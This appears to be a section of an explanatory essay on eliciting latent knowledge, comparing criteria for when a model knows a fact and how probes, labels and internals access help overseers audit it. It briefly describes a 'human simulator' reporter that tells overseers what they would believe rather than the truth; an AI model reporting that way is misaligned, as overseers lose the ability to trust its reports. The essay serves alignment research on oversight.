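A linear probe can also miss a represented fact. If a network records the diamond's safety as the exclusive-or of two features, later layers can combine them, but a linear probe with access to both will not detect the fact. Finally, a represented fact is trainable only if training produces the honest reporter and not the human simulator. The verdict for the chair swap is "unclear" for this reason, and a method that reliably favoured honest reporters would change it to "yes".

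### What more resources would change

More compute and skill make more facts verifiable. A path of a million moves is too long for one person to check by hand in a day, but a simple program could check it almost instantly. An expert might find tool marks on the swapped chair. More labels don't confirm any individual answer. Access to internals could help if the team could establish that the model tracks the swap and had reason to think the model is right. A fact stays unverifiable if every trace of it is gone, as with a thought that Alice never mentioned and has since forgotten.

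Whether a fact is trainable depends most on labels, and their quality can matter as much as their number. Christiano and colleagues note that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the labels' error rate only has to be well below 1 in 10,000. If training takes a billion examples, the limit is far stricter. They suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, so that training doesn't reward imitating arbitrary human choices. A more skilled team can label harder cases, and more compute can allow a larger model that learns more from the same labels. Access to the model's internals permits feedback that the impossibility theorem on behaviour doesn't cover. But extra labels won't help if the honest reporter and the human simulator agree on all of them.

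An organisation can derive more facts if it has more people, better people, or labels that give it more evidence. Access to the model's internals could make the largest difference. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code. Finding the universe's rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to familiar objects might take only a few years, because people could watch it run. However, the organisation can never derive facts about an event that left no trace in anything it can observe, including the model.

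Without access to internals, nothing is decodable. With access, whether a fact counts as decodable depends heavily on the labels. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states encode information about whether a model's output is true, but that this information generalises only within a skill. A team with labels for one skill might therefore wrongly conclude that the model has no such information about another. Expertise helps the team choose the right layer and baselines. A bigger probe would read more facts, but it would no longer be restricted, and no probe can read a fact about which the hidden states contain no information. It may be better to use the extra compute to let the model trace the ant's path before the probe reads the result.

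Whether a fact is represented depends only on the model and its input, not on the overseer. With more skill or better access, the team can get stronger evidence about whether the fact is represented, for example by altering a feature and observing what the model does, but the answer stays the same. This is why the machines in Bob's neurons can be represented while failing every other criterion.

### A purpose for each criterion

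The trainable criterion is best for designing a training run, because it concerns the labels the team can produce and how a reporter behaves outside the cases those labels cover. The verifiable criterion is best for proving a guarantee about a claim, because it limits the chance of accepting a false one. Derivability is best for guarantees about the overseer as a whole. If an organisation satisfied Christiano's dominance condition, it would have no reason to expect that the model knew of a danger the organisation had missed. Nobody has built such an organisation, so for now this criterion is mainly a target for theorists.

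Auditors of a finished model need the other two criteria. Decodability is the practical one to start with because a linear probe takes little compute, but an auditor should check what the output reveals before probing. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that when models write free answers, ten features of the visible text predict correctness on new data at least as well as hidden-state probes do. To claim that a model knew its plan was dangerous, the auditor has to show that the model represented the danger. A successful probe isn't enough, since a probe of Gemma can predict Qwen's mistakes without showing that Gemma knows about them.
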